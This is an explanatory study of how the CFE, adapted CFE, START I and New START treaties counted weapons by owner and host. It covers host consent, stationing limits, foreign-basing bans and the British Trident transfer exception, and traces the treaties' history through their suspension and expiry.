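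This cap of 153 tanks was the closest the 1990 treaty came to limiting what a host could accept, and it applied only to temporary deployments above the flank limit. The adapted treaty of 1999 introduced ceilings on everything within a state's territory.

### The abandoned limit on stationed forces

Alongside the group ceilings and the sufficiency rule, NATO's opening proposal of March 1989 included a "stationing rule", a separate limit on forces stationed outside their national territory. Its main target was the Soviet army in Eastern Europe.

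On 23 May the Warsaw Pact proposed a ceiling of 1.35 million troops for each side, of whom 350,000 could be stationed abroad. A week later President George Bush proposed limiting only American and Soviet troops, to 275,000 each. The Soviet Union had about 600,000 troops in Eastern Europe at the time, so either limit would have required a large Soviet withdrawal.

The Pact's proposed ceiling covered all foreign-stationed troops, including the British, French, Belgian, Dutch and Canadian forces in West Germany, while Bush's covered only American and Soviet troops. Since almost all the Pact's stationed troops were Soviet, the wider definition would have used up much more of NATO's allowance than of Moscow's.

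On 31 January 1990 Bush lowered the proposed limit to 195,000 American and 195,000 Soviet troops in Central Europe, and asked to be allowed another 30,000 American troops elsewhere in Europe. The Soviet Union accepted on 13 February, even though this allowed the United States 225,000 troops in all and the Soviet Union 195,000.

FAS's *Inspections and Verification*, a later part of the Senate committee's report, describes Western criticism of the agreement. Some critics asked why a treaty should set a number for Soviet troops in Eastern Europe when most governments there wanted them all to leave. Others worried that the 30,000 figure would have left the United States very little room if its forces had to leave Germany.

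By September the Soviet Union was planning to withdraw all its stationed forces. Secretary of State James Baker and his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, took the troop limits off the agenda. Baker said events had overtaken the limits. The treaty signed in November did not limit American or Soviet troop numbers.

Requiring host consent suited the new situation better than a ceiling. A ceiling of 195,000 could have been read as permission to keep that many soldiers in countries that wanted none, while a consent rule let each host set its own number, including zero. The consent rule, Article IV(5), did not cause the Soviet withdrawal. Moscow had decided to leave and was settling the details in bilateral agreements with each host government. The last of these, with Poland, dates from October 1991, before the treaty entered into force.

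### When the Eastern group dissolved

The treaty balanced two groups of states, but one of them, the Warsaw Pact, was breaking up during the negotiations. Hungary's parliament voted 232 to 0 in June 1990 to begin talks on leaving the Pact. The Pact's military structure dissolved the following spring, and the alliance ended in July 1991, a year before the treaty entered into force. Its former members remained a group for the treaty's purposes because they wanted to preserve the treaty.

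The Soviet Union's interests had already diverged from those of its Warsaw Pact allies. NATO had proposed that no state should have more than 30 per cent of all the equipment allowed in Europe, while Moscow wanted 35 to 40 per cent. As the Pact collapsed, Soviet negotiators argued that their forces now had to balance all of NATO alone, and asked for at least 40 per cent. The Eastern group's total was fixed, so a larger Soviet share left less for the other five members. At 40 per cent, the Soviet Union would have had 16,000 tanks and the other five 4,000 between them. Those five sided with NATO in September 1990, and the final allocation gave them 6,850.

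The Eastern group's limits also still applied after the Warsaw Pact dissolved. Poland could have raised its maximum after 1991 only if a former ally had lowered its own, because the group had used up its quota. Poland could not draw on NATO's spare quota of 858 tanks, which belonged to the other group. But as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee noted, nobody could force Poland to accept a lower maximum, so it did not need Moscow's approval for its existing forces. The Soviet Union's successor states divided its share among themselves in 1992.

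NATO's enlargement in 1999 made the groups even harder to defend. The drafters had foreseen that a state might leave one group for the other, but they provided only for an extraordinary conference to discuss it. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO that year but stayed in the treaty's Eastern group, so their tanks counted toward the same total as Russia's. Moving the three countries to the Western group would not have worked under the old ceilings either, because NATO's members would have had combined maximums of 22,664 tanks in a group limited to 20,000 (Arms Control Association, 1999). They held only 16,540, so the move would have required governments to give up unused allowances but no tanks.

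Poland and Germany were both in the central zone, and the zone's limits applied to each group across all of it. The United States would have needed only Poland's agreement under the treaty to move 500 active tanks from Bavaria to eastern Poland. On the text of Article IV, no total would have changed, because the tanks' owner, group and zone would all have stayed the same.

Russia argued that enlarging NATO without first modernising the treaty would violate it, according to a study from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg. This legal claim is doubtful, since joining an alliance does not add a tank to anyone's total. But Russia had good reason to complain about the counting rules. They were supposed to prevent NATO from massing forces near its eastern border, yet the counts would not change if American tanks moved several hundred kilometres closer to Russia.

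The governments' 1992 agreement on troop numbers had already set a separate ceiling for each country rather than for each group of countries. Another IFSH study calls this an early and often overlooked departure from the group principle.

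## National ceilings, territorial ceilings and host consent in the adapted CFE Treaty

In November 1999 the 30 parties to the CFE Treaty agreed in Istanbul to replace the group ceilings with two kinds of limit on individual countries. A national ceiling limits the equipment a state owns anywhere in the treaty area. A territorial ceiling limits the ground equipment on a state's soil, whoever owns it. An American tank in Germany would have counted toward both the American national ceiling and the German territorial ceiling.

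The adapted treaty never entered into force, so it can be judged only on its design, which is at least complete. The *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, OSCE, 1999) lists a national ceiling for every party and a territorial ceiling for every party except the United States and Canada, which have no territory in the area. It also lists the reports each party would have owed the others.

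### Two ledgers

The rules amount to a table with a row for each owner and a column for each host. The cell where the American row meets the German column holds the number of American tanks in Germany. If x(i, j) is the number of tanks that state i owns on the territory of state j, the limits are:

- National ceiling of owner i: x(i, 1) + x(i, 2) + … ≤ N(i), adding across the row.
- Territorial ceiling of host j: x(1, j) + x(2, j) + … ≤ T(j), adding down the column.

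Every tank counts against its owner's national ceiling and against the territorial ceiling of the country where it is located. A German tank in Germany therefore counts against both of Germany's ceilings, while an American tank there counts against the American national ceiling and the German territorial ceiling. Territorial ceilings cover tanks, armoured combat vehicles and artillery, while aircraft and helicopters have only national ceilings.

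| State | National ceiling (tanks) | Territorial ceiling (tanks) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,444 | 4,704 | 1,260 |
| Poland | 1,730 | 1,730 | 0 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 143 | 143 |
| Russia | 6,350 | 6,350 | 0 |
| United States | 1,812 | None (no territory in the area) | – |

A state's national ceiling could not exceed its territorial ceiling. Only seven states had a territorial tank ceiling above their national one: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain. Together they had room for 2,532 foreign tanks even if each filled its own national ceiling at home. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, then NATO's newest members, had no such room, so they could host foreign tanks permanently only by keeping fewer of their own.

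Under the 1990 treaty, the United States could have moved 500 tanks from Bavaria to eastern Poland without changing any total. Suppose instead that the adapted treaty is in force and Germany has all 3,444 tanks it is allowed, all of them at home. Poland has 1,577, the number it promised in 1999 not to exceed after 2001. The United States has 1,000 tanks in Germany, and no other ally has any there.

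| Account | Ceiling | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| American national | 1,812 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| German national | 3,444 | 3,444 | 3,444 |
| Polish national | 1,730 | 1,577 | 1,577 |
| German territorial | 4,704 | 4,444 | 3,944 |
| Polish territorial | 1,730 | 1,577 | 2,077 |

The move does not change the three countries' national totals, but it puts Poland 347 tanks over its territorial ceiling. Poland would be in breach unless an exception applied. So would the United States, because Article V also requires owners to keep their forces abroad within the host's ceiling.

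The parties would also have reported each stationed tank twice. Every three months, the owner would have listed its ground equipment by host country, and the host would have listed all ground equipment on its soil, including other states'. If the United States reported 500 of its tanks in Poland and Poland reported 400 American tanks, the other parties would have known that at least one report was wrong.

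### The host's consent

The 1990 treaty required a host's agreement to stationing but specified little about the form of that agreement. Article I(3) of the adapted treaty requires "explicit consent", which the host must give in advance and keep in effect. Article XIII applies this rule to permanent stationing, transit, exercises and temporary deployments. It covers all five categories of equipment, so a host could refuse foreign aircraft even though they do not count toward its territorial ceiling. Article I(3) also allows a relevant United Nations Security Council resolution as an alternative to the host's consent.

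A host had to give its consent by notifying all the other parties. In the protocol on information exchange, "headroom" is the gap between a host's own holdings at home and its territorial ceiling. A host that let another state use some of its headroom had to announce the state's name, the maximum number of weapons, the start date and the duration. It could not promise the same headroom to two allies at once. With 1,577 tanks of its own, Poland could have authorised 153 American tanks or divided that number between American and British tanks.

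These notices would have made it harder for a stationing state to claim a vague or expired permission. But neither article sets a deadline for equipment to leave after the host withdraws consent.

### Exceeding or raising a ceiling

NATO planned to defend its new members mainly by reinforcing them in a crisis, which rigid territorial ceilings would have prevented. The treaty therefore allowed forces to exceed territorial ceilings in several situations, but national ceilings still applied in all of them.

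| Reason | Maximum above the territorial ceiling | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic temporary deployment | 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles, 140 artillery pieces | Notification and an explanatory report |
| Exceptional temporary deployment | 459 tanks, 723 armoured combat vehicles, 420 artillery pieces | Also a conference of all parties within seven days |
| Military exercise | The host's limit for temporary deployments | 42 days' notice; treated as a temporary deployment after 42 days |
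| UN or OSCE peace operation | None | Duration consistent with the mandate |
| Transit | None for the countries crossed | 21 days in any one country, 42 in total |

The negotiators took the figures of 153 and 459 from the 1990 treaty's reinforcement rule for the flanks. Under the adapted treaty, most states could receive up to 459 in exceptional circumstances. Ten states in the north and south, including Norway, Turkey and Georgia, could receive no more than 153.

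The 347 excess tanks in Poland could therefore have stayed as an exceptional deployment. Poland and the United States would have had to explain it at a conference lasting up to 48 hours, but the other parties could not have vetoed it there. Article VII also sets no maximum length for a temporary deployment, so one could have lasted for years. The states involved would have had to update their report to the other parties every two months until the host was back under its ceiling.

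A state could raise a ceiling permanently only if another state lowered its own by the same amount. Within each five-year period, a state could add 40 tanks or 20 per cent of its ceiling, whichever was greater, up to 150 tanks. Twenty per cent of Poland's ceiling was 346 tanks, so the cap of 150 would have applied. Germany could have transferred 150 tanks of its territorial ceiling to Poland on 90 days' notice. Any party, including Russia, could have blocked a larger transfer by objecting within 60 days. The ten northern and southern states could trade territorial ceilings only with one another or with the parts of Russia and Ukraine that had their own flank limits.

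A state could also convert storage rights into active ones. For every extra tank it wanted in active units, its national and territorial ceilings each fell by four. The Czech Republic had a ceiling of 957 tanks, of which 754 could be active. In a statement attached to OSCE's *Final Act of the Conference of the States Parties to the Treaty* (1999), it promised to convert all its storage rights, which would have left both its ceilings at 795. It would have been allowed 41 more active tanks but 162 fewer tanks in total.

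Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic and other Central European states promised not to raise their territorial ceilings if other states showed similar restraint. Poland made its promise conditional on Belarus's ceilings and on Russian force levels in Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave on Poland's northern border. Russia replied that it had no plans to station "substantial additional combat forces" in the region that includes Kaliningrad and Pskov. These were political commitments outside the treaty text.

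### Russian forces in Georgia and Moldova

The consent rule was tested before any state had ratified the adapted treaty, because Russian forces had stayed in Georgia and Moldova after the Soviet Union broke up. In November 1999 Russia promised to withdraw all 2,600 of its soldiers from Moldova by 2002 and to close two of its four bases in Georgia, as RFE/RL (1999) reported from Istanbul.

Georgia and Russia based their agreement on the new treaty's figures. Georgia's national and territorial ceilings were both 220 tanks, so it had no room for Russian tanks if it filled its own quota. In their joint statement, Russia promised to cut its equipment in Georgia by the end of 2000 to 153 tanks, 241 armoured combat vehicles and 140 artillery pieces, the exact limits of a basic temporary deployment. Georgia agreed to allow that deployment at the bases in Batumi and Akhalkalaki, while Russia would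 leave Vaziani and Gudauta by July 2001. The two governments put off deciding how long Russia could use the remaining bases, and the treaty set no time limit either, so Georgia had agreed to the amount of Russian equipment without a date for its removal.

Moldova renounced its right to receive even temporary foreign deployments, because its constitution prohibits foreign forces on its territory. Russia committed to remove or destroy its treaty-limited equipment there by the end of 2001.

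Russia carried out part of these promises, as Lachowski (2008) describes in *Conventional arms control*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. After Russia's first withdrawal from Georgia, the two countries quarrelled over the remaining bases until 2005, when Russia agreed to leave during 2008. It handed over Akhalkalaki in June 2007 and Batumi that November, ahead of schedule. The base at Gudauta, in the separatist region of Abkhazia, remained in dispute. In Moldova, Russia had removed its treaty-limited equipment by 2001, but it kept troops and about 20,000 tonnes of ammunition in the separatist region of Trans-Dniester. It said it would remove them only after a political settlement there, but it supported the separatist authorities, whose position made a settlement unlikely.

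The soldiers and ammunition that Russia still had in Moldova would not have counted toward either the national or the territorial ceilings, because they are not among the five categories of equipment. The consent rule in Article I(3) covers only those same categories. The case against Russia therefore rested on its Istanbul promises and on Moldova's general right to decide who may keep troops on its soil.

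Equipment in separatist areas was a separate problem because no state declared it. In 2007 Azerbaijan estimated that Armenia was hiding up to 316 tanks in Nagorno-Karabakh, an area of Azerbaijan then under Armenian control. Armenia and Azerbaijan were each entitled to 220 tanks in total. Azerbaijan had itself exceeded its limit, at first by 41 tanks and later by 99.

The adapted treaty only partly solves this problem. Article IV requires some party to account for and control all equipment in the area, and lets any party raise the matter when a state cannot exercise its authority. But a host's territorial account includes only the foreign equipment it "permits" there. Azerbaijan had not permitted any Armenian tanks, so they would not have counted toward its ceiling. Armenia would have had to count them as its own only if it admitted to owning them or others could prove it, and until then neither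 country would have counted them.

### The dispute over ratification

NATO's members refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia kept its promises on Georgia and Moldova. The alliance made the link official in a communiqué from its own Istanbul summit of June 2004, according to Civil Georgia's *NATO Urges Russia to Implement 1999 Commitments for Troop Withdrawal*. Russia ratified the treaty that year and argued that the promises were political commitments with no bearing on it. Russia was right that the treaty text does not make entry into force depend on them. But the parties recorded both sets of promises in the Final Act they adopted when they signed the treaty, so the connection dates from the signing.

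The delay kept the 1990 rules in force, and Russia's complaints about them grew as NATO expanded. In a Foreign Ministry statement attached to *Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative* (Loshchinin, 2007), Russia called the old treaty "hopelessly outdated" and accused Western governments of blocking the new one on "far-fetched pretexts". It complained that the enlarged alliance had exceeded its group limits and that some new members were outside the treaty. It also objected to the limits on its forces in parts of its own territory, saying these limits hindered the fight against terrorism. The adapted treaty would have kept such limits, including one of 1,300 tanks in parts of northern and southern Russia.

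American plans to use military facilities in Bulgaria and Romania added to the dispute. Russia claimed that the United States would station 5,000 troops in each country, in breach of the treaty and of NATO's 1997 promise not to station "substantial combat forces" permanently in new member states. The United States replied that it would rotate units smaller than a brigade, which it did not consider substantial. In May 2007 its delegation also argued that the 1990 treaty allowed one group's forces on the other group's territory if the host consented and group totals stayed within their limits.

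Russia's and NATO's positions each worked against some of their own interests. The adapted treaty would have given Russia a limit on American tanks in Bulgaria and Romania, which the 1990 treaty did not. Each country's national and territorial tank ceilings were equal, and neither country could exceed its territorial ceiling by more than 153 tanks. By refusing to ratify, NATO denied Russia those limits but also went without the stronger consent rule it wanted Russia to respect. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia had offered to join the adapted treaty once it entered into force, which would have answered another Russian complaint.

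A. A. Khramchikhin, a Russian analyst whom Lachowski cites, thought Moscow was exaggerating the danger. He pointed out that Russia did not use its full quotas and that NATO had cut its forces in Europe. He estimated that without the limits, NATO could increase its superiority over Russia from two or three times to 10 or 15 times.

### Suspension and withdrawal

In June 2007 an extraordinary conference in Vienna ended without agreement. Russia had proposed that the parties ratify the adapted treaty and abolish the flank limits by mid-2008, or at least apply the treaty provisionally from 1 July. On 13 July President Putin signed a decree suspending Russia's participation from 12 December.

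During those five months the United States proposed "parallel actions", under which NATO members would move toward ratification while Russia carried out its remaining promises. France and Germany favoured concessions to Russia, while other allies insisted on full withdrawal first. Diplomats from all 30 parties discussed the plan at Bad Saarow in Germany in the autumn, but could not agree on what Russia had promised in 1999 or on whether to lift the flank limits, as Russia demanded.

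Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty had a weak legal basis. The treaty provides for withdrawal but not suspension, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to suspend a treaty under the treaty's own terms or with the consent of all the other parties. Russia had no such provision or consent, although it maintained that the suspension was lawful. NATO initially said only that it was "deeply disappointed", according to RFE/RL's *NATO 'Disappointed' At Russian Withdrawal From CFE Treaty* (2007). By June 2023, NATO was saying that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty "without a legal basis".

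Russia and Georgia went to war in August 2008, and Russian troops have since remained in Abkhazia and South Ossetia against Georgia's will. In 2011 NATO members that were parties to the treaty stopped sending Russia data on their forces and stopped accepting its inspections. Russia announced in 2015 that it would no longer attend the Joint Consultative Group, where the parties discussed compliance, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023).

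Putin began Russia's formal withdrawal from the treaty in May 2023, and it took effect at midnight on 7 November (TASS, 2023). That day, the NATO allies announced that they would suspend the treaty for "as long as necessary". NATO named host-nation consent among the principles Russia had disregarded.

The American suspension began on 7 December and applied to every other party as well as Russia. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, Sullivan (2023) justified it by a fundamental change of circumstances, citing Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine. The Arms Control Association reported that the State Department also defended the suspension on military grounds, saying it would remove restrictions affecting "planning, deployments, and exercises".

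Ukraine has since moved to free itself from the remaining regional limits. President Volodymyr Zelensky suspended the 1996 flank agreement by decree, according to a September 2026 Romanian report by Antena 3, *Zelenski suspendă prevederile tratatului internațional din 1996 care limita numărul de tancuri*. The agreement had limited Ukraine to 400 tanks in the Odesa region, and the 1999 negotiators kept that figure as a territorial limit.

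## How START counted weapons and barred basing abroad

Under the adapted CFE Treaty, an American tank in Germany would have counted once for its owner and once for its host. START I had a simpler rule for long-range nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to base them permanently only on their own territory, so the owner and host would always be the same state. New START repeated the rule in 2010, but neither treaty is in force now.

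### Warheads counted by type

START I, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), set two main limits for each side to meet within seven years of entry into force: 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles (ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers) and 6,000 warheads "attributed" to those vehicles.

The negotiators listed the attributed number of warheads for each type of missile in a memorandum, and every deployed missile of that type counted as that many warheads, regardless of how many it carried. Satellites can photograph silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, so the agreed numbers let each side calculate a warhead count from the launchers it could see.

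For missiles, the attributed number was also the maximum number of reentry vehicles that either side could deploy on each missile, and inspectors could examine individual missiles to check. A missile with fewer warheads still counted in full, so the total for missiles could be higher than the real number but was rarely lower. The Soviet SS-11 was an exception because it could carry three reentry vehicles that hit the same target area and still count as one warhead.

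An owner could lower the number of warheads attributed to some existing missile types, by up to 1,250 warheads in total. All ICBMs of one type at the same base had to have the same attributed number, so anyone who knew a missile's base also knew how many warheads it counted as.

New types of missile needed a different rule, because a state could test a large missile with one warhead and add more later. START counted a new type as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles in any of its flight tests. For most new types, the count also could not be lower than 40 per cent of the weight the missile could throw, divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. A new missile that could throw 2,000 kg and had flown only with a single 150 kg reentry vehicle would have counted as five warheads (800 ÷ 150 = 5.3).

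### The discount for bombers

By contrast, START usually attributed fewer warheads to a bomber than it could carry. An American heavy bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, though it was allowed to carry 20, and a Soviet one counted as eight, though it was allowed to carry 16. These figures applied only to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet of these bombers, and each additional one counted as the number of cruise missiles it was equipped to carry. A bomber that carried only bombs or shorter-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many were on board.

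Suppose the United States had 160 bombers, each equipped for 20 cruise missiles. The first 150 would count as 1,500 warheads and the other ten as 200, for a total of 1,700, although the bombers could carry 3,200. The next table adds a comparable Soviet force and the count under New START.

| Force | Could carry | START I count | New START count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 American bombers, 20 missiles each | 3,200 | 1,700 | 160 |
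| 190 Soviet bombers, 16 missiles each | 3,040 | 1,600 | 190 |

The 151st American bomber would have counted as twice as many warheads toward the ceiling as the 150th, which gave the United States a reason to stop at 150. A side with 6,000 attributed warheads, exactly at the ceiling, could still have had many more. With 4,500 warheads on missiles and 150 bombers carrying 20 cruise missiles each, the United States would have had 7,500.

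The negotiators understood this. An early 1990s article published by the Naval Submarine League, an American association, says the American aims in the talks included deeper cuts in the most destabilising weapons and overall equality between two very different forces. It also mentions "complex counting rules" as a means of capturing real military capability. The bomber discount fits the first aim, because a bomber takes hours to reach its target and is a poor weapon for a surprise attack. A separate limit of 4,900 on missile warheads also fits that aim, because it meant that a side could use its full 6,000 only by assigning at least 1,100 to bombers.

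### What New START counted instead

By 2010 the two governments wanted a count closer to the number of weapons they deployed. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), known as New START, counted each reentry vehicle on a missile as one warhead. A missile that carried four reentry vehicles, but whose type was attributed eight warheads, would have counted as eight under START I and four under New START.

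START I had also treated almost every launcher as if it held a missile until the owner destroyed the launcher. The State Department fact sheet *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010) gives two examples. The United States had retired its Peacekeeper missile, but the empty silos still counted as deployed launchers. So did 96 tubes on four submarines, even though the navy had converted the submarines to other uses and the tubes could no longer hold ballistic missiles.

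New START counted a launcher as deployed only if it contained a missile. It added a third ceiling, of 800, on deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers combined, to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers. This more realistic count required more reporting. Each side had to notify the other whenever it loaded a missile into a launcher or removed one, and every missile had its own identifier in a shared database.

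Bombers remained the exception. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers in peacetime, so a literal count would have been near zero. The negotiators instead assigned each deployed bomber one warhead. Outside estimates exceed the treaty totals partly because analysts typically include the weapons stored at bomber bases. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites estimates of about 1,700 deployed strategic warheads on each side, although both countries said they were observing the limit of 1,550.

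### Permanent bases at home

Both treaties counted a weapon against its owner. The ban on foreign basing ensured that this rule never conflicted with counting a weapon against the country hosting it. In Article V(28) of START I, each side agreed not to base the weapons covered by the treaty "outside its national territory". The Eighth Agreed Statement, in a legally binding annex to the treaty, explained that each side could base them only at permanent bases named in the treaty and equipped to support them for the long term.

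A ban on every presence abroad would have disrupted normal operations, so the statement left three kinds of movement free:

- Submarines and aircraft could pass through or over foreign and international areas as general international law permits.
- Submarines could visit foreign ports.
- Heavy bombers could be in another country temporarily, "for purposes not inconsistent with the Treaty".

The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* gives conventional military operations against a third state as an example of such a purpose. A bomber visiting another country still counted toward its owner's total. If ten American bombers with long-range cruise missiles had flown to England, they would have continued to count as 100 warheads in the American total, and Britain had no total to add them to.

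A side that kept bombers abroad for more than 30 days had to notify the other through diplomatic channels before the 30 days were up. If it had more than 30 bombers abroad at once, it had to give that notice within 48 hours. Ten bombers could therefore spend four weeks in England without notice, while 31 would have required notice even for a visit of a few days.

These rules set no maximum length for a stay, like the adapted CFE Treaty's rules on temporary deployments. The wording also leaves unclear whether the 30 days applied to each aircraft or to a continuous presence. If they applied to each aircraft, the United States could have kept ten bombers in England indefinitely without notice by replacing them every four weeks. The Soviet Union could have challenged this as permanent basing but would have struggled to prove it. In the statement, the parties committed to discuss ambiguities and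 said that they "do not rule out" inspections or visits in certain cases. According to the American analysis, this gave neither side a right to inspect abroad.

New START's version, Article IV(11), is shorter. It contains the same ban and the same freedom of passage and port visits, and it allows either side to locate bombers abroad temporarily if it notifies the other.

### Guam and the meaning of national territory

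A ban on basing weapons outside national territory requires the parties to agree on what that territory is. According to the American analysis, US territory includes the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Guam, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Virgin Islands.

The most important case was Guam, a western Pacific island closer to Vladivostok than to Hawaii, where American heavy bombers periodically operated from Andersen Air Force Base. In the Eighteenth Agreed Statement, both sides recorded that no heavy bombers were permanently based there when they signed the treaty, so Andersen was not on the list of bomber bases. If the United States later based heavy bombers there permanently, it would have to add Andersen to the list, accept inspections and report visits by bombers.

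According to the American analysis, this statement changed neither side's rights and was included only for emphasis. But by signing it, the Soviet Union showed that it accepted that the United States could base bombers on Guam without breaking Article V(28). Much also depended on the word "permanently". Bombers staying temporarily at Andersen were on American soil, so the notice rule for bombers abroad did not apply, and the base was not open to inspection because it was not on the list.

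### The dispute over Holy Loch

The two governments also disagreed about what counted as a base. American missile submarines had operated from Holy Loch in Scotland for almost 30 years. The Soviet Union had complained about such bases in 1972, and the complaint became more serious under START I because basing abroad would now violate the treaty.

The United States argued that the submarines' permanent bases were at home and that they only operated from Holy Loch, even if for long periods. The Soviet Union called this basing and also wanted some right to inspect American forces in other countries. According to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis of Certain Correspondence Related to the Treaty*, the deadlock ended when the United States decided to close the site for reasons unrelated to arms control. Its new Ohio-class submarines could operate from home ports without the support ships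 at Holy Loch.

Secretary of State James Baker informed the Soviet government of the decision in a letter and said the United States would not set up similar facilities. The Soviet government replied that it had none and would not create any. Both letters are dated 31 July 1991, the day the treaty was signed, but they were political commitments and not part of the treaty. The treaty therefore never settled whether a submarine that operates from a foreign port for months is based there, and a new agreement that copied Article V(28) would leave the same question open.

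### Why both sides could accept the ban

An ICBM can reach its target from a silo in North Dakota or Siberia, so moving it to an ally's territory would add little except the risk that the ally might withdraw its consent. Submarines with long-range missiles can cover their targets from waters near home. Heavy bombers gain more from foreign airfields, but they can refuel in the air, and the treaty let them use those airfields temporarily. Holy Loch is good evidence that the ban constrained the United States little in practice, because it was the only disputed American site and Washington gave it up after deciding that it no longer needed it.

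The ban made Washington give up a more valuable option than Moscow did, because Washington's allies were the ones near the other side's territory. The exceptions for port visits and temporary airfields made up for much of this, since a country with many allies gets more use out of them than a country with few.

Geography mattered more for the weapons that START I did not cover. The treaty listed the B-52, B-1 and B-2 as American heavy bombers and the Tu-95 and Tu-160 as Soviet ones. It did not cover fighter aircraft and their bombs, short-range missiles or nuclear artillery, so its ban on basing abroad did not affect the bombs at Büchel. As in SALT, the American aircraft that depended on bases near Soviet territory stayed outside the limits.

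The United States later complained about this omission. According to Fox News, in February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, cited Russia's tactical nuclear weapons as one reason New START no longer suited the United States. The two sides' positions had reversed since the SALT talks, probably because Russia now has many more shorter-range warheads than the United States has bombs in Europe.

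The ban also assumed that each side's home bases would stay within one country. The Soviet Union broke up five months after signing, which left some of its bases in newly independent Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The ban did not affect the American missiles sold to Britain, because a separate provision covered transfers to allies.

### Since New START expired

New START took effect in 2011 for ten years, and in 2021 the two governments extended it by the maximum of five. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped inspections and data exchanges, but said it would respect the numerical limits. The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty by blocking verification, but never of exceeding the limits, according to *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, an ABC News report republished by the radio station WHEE.

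President Trump at first welcomed Russia's September 2025 offer to keep to the limits for another year, but Washington had not answered it when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Salon's *We're at risk of an arms race* (2026) cites an Axios report that the two sides were discussing a "good faith" arrangement to keep following the rules. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months. Neither government is known to have published such a deal. If it existed, it would have run out in August, when Kommersant wrote that the two countries had lived for half a year without arms control.

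The Shenzhen declaration of 19 November did not replace the treaty. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to the text published in Sputnik's *Trump, Putin, Xi Discussed International Situation, Strategic Stability* (2026). The same words appear in the preamble of START I. The promised dialogue on nuclear risks has no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

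The United States and Russia therefore set their own limits on their long-range forces. The ban on foreign basing ended along with the ceilings, as did New START's requirement to report bombers abroad. The United States could now base B-52s permanently in England, and Russia could base Tu-95s in Belarus, without breaking any bilateral treaty. They would still need the host's consent and have to obey the NPT's ban on transferring nuclear weapons or control over them.

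## Transfers to allies and the British Trident exception

START counted a missile against its owner, so a party could have lowered its own total by giving missiles to an ally. Suppose the United States had been exactly at START I's ceilings of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, and had given an ally 50 submarine missiles, with their launchers, that each counted as eight warheads. The American totals would have fallen to 1,550 and 5,600. The United States could then have built 50 replacements, leaving the two allies together with 400 more warheads than before, even though every American declaration would have been accurate.

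Britain and France were not parties to START, so a missile given to either would no longer have counted against any limit. The CFE Treaty largely avoided this problem because the allies that received American tanks, such as Greece, were parties with limits of their own.

### From non-circumvention to a ban on transfers

In Article XII of SALT II, each side promised not to circumvent the treaty through other states or in any other way. The Soviet Union had also wanted an explicit ban on transfers, but the United States refused. NATO governments still worried that Moscow would use Article XII to object to American help with their forces. In June 1979, shortly after the signing, the United States assured them that the article would not affect existing patterns of cooperation or prevent cooperation in modernising allied forces. The United States also said it would consider requests for weapons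 and technology case by case.

A non-circumvention clause can cover many kinds of evasion, but the parties have to agree that a state's action defeated the treaty's limits. Under a ban on transfers, they only have to establish that a state transferred an item the treaty limits. SALT II never entered into force, so its parties never had to apply Article XII to a sale.

Article XVI of START I barred each side from taking on international obligations that conflicted with the treaty. The First Agreed Statement barred each side from transferring treaty-limited weapons to third states. Both provisions exempted "patterns of cooperation" that already existed between a party and a third state when the treaty was signed.

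The ban covered the weapons themselves. If a missile was stored and transported in stages, START treated its first stage as the whole missile, so a party could not have avoided the ban by shipping that stage separately. But the First Agreed Statement did not mention designs or technical advice, which can also help an ally build a missile.

Article XIII of New START contained both the ban and the exemption. It prohibited transfers to "third parties", where START I had said "third States", but the exemption still covered only cooperation with a state. That wording would have prohibited a transfer to a company or an alliance's joint force, even as part of an existing pattern of cooperation. The American government's analysis, published as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New START ABA*, adds that the ban on conflicting obligations covered informal arrangements between governments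 as well as written agreements.

### One missile, from Georgia to a British submarine

Both governments acknowledged only one existing pattern of cooperation, the American supply of submarine missiles to Britain. Britain builds its own submarines and warheads but buys the missiles under a 1963 sales agreement, which originally covered Polaris and was later extended to Trident. The United States' 1967 interpretation of the NPT permits the sale because it holds that the treaty restricts warheads but not the missiles that carry them.

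Under START I, a Trident II missile bound for Britain would have passed through these stages:

1. The missile became subject to the treaty when it left the factory. It was then an American non-deployed missile and did not yet add to the totals for deployed missiles and warheads.
2. The US Navy stored it at Kings Bay, a submarine base in Georgia, and prepared it for a submarine.
3. A British submarine collected it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Notifications* gives the United States 48 hours after completing a transfer to tell Moscow the number and type of items, the date and the place. The missile was now British, and Britain had no START account.
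4. Britain fitted its own warheads, and the submarine went on patrol. Neither the missile nor the warheads counted toward any ceiling.
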